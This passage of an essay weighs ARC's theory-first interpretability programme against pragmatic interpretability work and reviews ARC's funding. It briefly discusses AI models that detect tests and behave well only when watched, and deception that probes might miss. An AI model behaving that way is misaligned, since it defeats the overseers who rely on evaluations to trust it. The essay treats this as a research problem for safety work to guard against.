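Part of ARC's work is well suited to AI. Models now prove major theorems, and one has disproved a stronger version of ARC's conjecture about sampling. A computer can measure an estimator's error and running time, so an AI could try thousands of designs and keep the best. But METR's results suggest that models are much weaker where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical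 arguments.

ARC's most important gaps are conceptual. It has no definition of "mechanistic" and no general way to write down a network's structure. A model that could prove any true statement would be of limited help until somebody found the right statement to prove. AI progress is therefore likely to speed up ARC's mathematics more than the conceptual work that the mathematics depends on.

This also bears on whether ARC should start now or wait for better AI. If future models could do the conceptual work themselves, early research would add little, and *c* in the calculation above would be small. Christiano expects AI's strategic and conceptual work to remain unreliable "slop" for some time, even as AI accelerates everything else. In a crisis, people would also have little attention to spare, and might not understand an AI's solution to an unfamiliar problem quickly enough to trust it.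 He doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see how today's methods fail, because the failures he fears are larger versions of ones that have already happened. These are good reasons to work on the concepts early, but weaker reasons to spend scarce human time now on calculations that a model may soon do in an afternoon.

### Quick results or protection against the worst case

Many interpretability researchers responded to the same shortage of time by choosing smaller goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now pick problems that seem necessary for AI to go well and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning,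 and develop new ones only if those fail. The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and then testing the findings on a proxy task.

Nanda's own results pushed him in this direction. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and described them as a "really boring technique" that works. In the summary of the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. A later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model notices that it is being tested. In that research, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction had worked better than more complex methods. Arb Research estimates that the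 equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people now work on pragmatic interpretability.

Pragmatists argue, in part, that a team working on a proxy task can find out within weeks whether its method beats a simple one, whereas a team trying to understand a whole network may spend years on an approach before learning that it doesn't work. Sparse autoencoders illustrate this risk, because researchers put a great deal of effort into them before comparing them carefully with simpler tools.

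Defenders of the ambitious approach expect a real understanding of networks to be useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, so they object to judging it by its effect on a chosen measure. Leo Gao still defends full understanding as a goal, and a commenter on Christiano's post said the field was mistaken to have largely given up on it. The commenter argued that researchers who completely understand a small network can move on to bigger ones and drop unnecessary detail as they go, but that those who start with rough descriptions of a big network can't recover the basic explanations they skipped.

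ARC has a different objection to the pragmatic approach, based on the worst case. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the tested situations, and a model that can detect tests could behave well in all of them but badly elsewhere. Winer's rule is that mechanistic methods must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He applies it to a network's parts as well as its outputs. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic method may not conclude that they always do. A probe breaks this rule because it learns from examples and its users trust it on new ones.

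Winer also explains that studying the parts one at a time isn't enough, because many neurons together might produce deception that no single neuron could. He wants to break a network into pieces that are each too simple to be dangerous and that can't combine to produce a bad outcome. No current method does this for a large model, so probes may be the best protection available, though they aren't guaranteed to detect well-hidden deception.

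The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Nanda wants a portfolio of methods, and his team's advice is about what additional researchers should do, not what everyone should do. Christiano likes ambitious interpretability and says he understands why others have chosen something more practical, but he thinks the safety community is undervaluing work like ARC's. His evidence is mainly his own estimate of the benefit, which he published while recruiting, and he describes his preference for ARC's approach as biased.

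The case for a theory-first programme depends largely on whether ordinary methods, applied well, could control superhuman AI. If they could, an extra researcher probably does more good by improving them, with quick feedback to catch mistakes. If they are going to break down, better results on proxy tasks will mostly give researchers more time, and someone needs to have an alternative ready to work on. Even on Christiano's figures, the first case is at least twice as likely as the second. This supports putting most researchers on pragmatic work but more than a handful on theory-first work, since a team that starts only after the methods have failed may not have time to finish.

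### What the funders did

Public records show that several major funders have supported ARC, but contain little about what the funders thought of its theory. By July 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had listed two general support grants to ARC, one for $265,000 and one for $1,250,000 in November 2022. Its page for the smaller grant describes ARC's aim as developing alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and that will scale to future systems, and places this within the funder's focus on risks from advanced AI. The page does not estimate ARC's chances of success or compare the grant with other uses of the money.

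The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for a small number of donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its published list contains these recommendations for ARC:

| Round | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | ARC, general support | $2,179,000 |
| First half of 2023 | ARC's evaluations team | $3,247,000 |
| 2024 | ARC, general support | $197,000 |
| 2025 and 2026 | None listed | – |

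The evaluations team later became METR, so the $3,247,000 grant did not fund work on explaining networks. The 2022 grants for general support went to ARC when it did both kinds of work, and the records don't show how it divided the money. Only the $197,000 from 2024 clearly went to ARC after the split.

The fund's two latest lists don't show who applied, so ARC's absence from them doesn't mean that the fund turned it down. A lack of money can't easily explain its absence in 2026, when the fund had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round and ended up recommending $63.64 million. Competition was tighter the year before. Mowshowitz (2025), who had by then been a recommender for the fund three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many good applicants were growing beyond the fund's ability to support them.

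The fund's donors haven't avoided theory either. In 2026 Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were together to give $1,019,000 to Dovetail, which works on the mathematics of agents, and $500,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program, another theoretical project. They were also to give $207,000 for James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification. These projects differ from ARC's, so the grants show only that a theoretical approach doesn't disqualify an applicant.

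The lists give the purpose of each grant, usually "general support", but not why it was made. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does show how the fund arrived at some of the amounts. Separate groups of assessors with different priorities made recommendations. For one project on the theory of agents, the main group recommended $43,000, a group concerned with freedom recommended $97,000, and a group concerned with fairness recommended nothing. The announcement doesn't explain why they disagreed.

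Governments have also begun to fund alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. It added £12 million when it announced the first 60 grants, bringing the total to £27 million. AISI gives a general reason similar to Christiano's, that methods that work on today's models may not hold up as systems become more capable. This supports funding alternatives, but it doesn't favour ARC's over others.

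Without published reasons, a donor has to estimate the value independently, and the result depends far more on the chance of success than on the budget. If the work behind Christiano's estimate costs $30 million, reducing takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points costs $75 million per point. If the chance of success is 0.1% instead of 10%, the cost rises to $7.5 billion per point. Doubling the budget only doubles the cost per point, so a donor would learn more from a careful outside review of ARC's odds than from its accounts. The funders' public records contain no such review.

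Money alone would help least with the work the programme most needs. Winer says that building estimators for new kinds of computation is easy to divide among academics. One could extend the work on random networks to transformers, while others took on Turing machines or a problem from condensed matter physics. Grants could expand this work quickly, and its results are easy to check. But the problem of real-world data currently requires too much background to hand over in this way. Defining what an AI should aim for requires someone who understands both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and Winer thinks few people do.
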